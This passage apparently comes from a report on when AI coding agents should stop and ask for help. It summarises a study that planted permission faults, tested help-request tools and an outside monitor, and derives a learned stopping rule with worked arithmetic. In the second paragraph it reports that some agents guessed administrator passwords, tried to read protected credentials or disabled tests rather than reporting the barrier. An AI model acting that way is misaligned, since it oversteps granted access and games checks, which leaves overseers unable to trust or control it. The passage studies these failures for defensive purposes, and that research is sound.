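*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) shows why it isn't enough to tell an agent to stop whenever it notices that it is stuck. The study introduced faults into solvable programming tasks, such as making the source code read-only so that only someone with higher privileges could restore access. For each rollout, it marked the step at which the agent had seen enough evidence to know that it needed outside help. An agent had reached that point once it had seen its edit refused, found that the administrator owned the file, and failed to change the permissions.

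Across eight models, agents facing such barriers collected enough evidence in 98.6% of rollouts, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34% continued until they reached the limit, usually 80 steps. They could have ended the task at any time and reported it as unverified. Some instead guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials, or disabled tests. Every such request that the researchers detected came after the agent had collected enough evidence.

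Adding a tool for requesting human help cut the average number of further calls to 17.5 and the share of rollouts that reached the limit to 6.7%. It had a small drawback on temporary faults, where agents asked for help in ten rollouts although another try would have worked. Some models hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B, for example, requested help in only 19.7% of rollouts with a lasting barrier.

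For that model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor outside the agent that checked the tools' responses for telling combinations, such as a refused edit, a file owned by the administrator and a failed attempt to change the permissions. When it found one, it inserted a reminder and a partly completed request for help. On new tasks, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script removed the barrier after each request, the agent's task completion rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without faults hardly changed.

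This is good evidence that detecting a problem and acting on it are separate abilities, and that software can supply the second. It is less direct evidence for a rule based on plan instability, because a locked folder is easier to recognise than an unreliable plan, and because the monitor only reminded the agent, which could still carry on. For a payment or deletion, the company should go further and have the software that carries it out refuse the call until the deferral rule has passed it, whether or not the agent agrees that it should stop.

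An outside rule can still stop too often. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, learn readable rules from past rollouts, much like the condition-based triggers described earlier. One might fire whenever the agent repeats an action and the tool call fails. Since this can happen in a successful rollout too, the software accumulates evidence over several steps. Each step multiplies the evidence, which starts at 1, by

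$$\frac{e^{\lambda X}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}},$$

where $X$ is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it doesn't, $p_0$ is a reference rate of firing, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly each step counts. With $p_0 = 0.2$ and $e^\lambda = 4$, the evidence grows by a factor of 2.5 when the rule fires and shrinks by a factor of 0.625 when it doesn't. If the software stops the agent once the evidence reaches 10, three firings in a row are enough and two aren't.

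The learned rule cut a small coding agent's token use by 34%, but stopped 13.6% of the rollouts that didn't need stopping. Its guarantee against false alarms assumes exchangeability within each class, meaning that future rollouts resemble past ones, both among those that need intervention and among those that don't.

Whoever receives a deferred task also needs to know where it stands. In the study of coding agents, 74% of requests for help contained enough information for the recipient to act immediately, according to an automated judge. Almost all of the requests described the barrier clearly, but 36% left out part of what the agent had already done or checked. When a plan is unstable, the company's software can add much of this information itself, including the competing plans, the step where they diverge, and any actions the agent has already taken.
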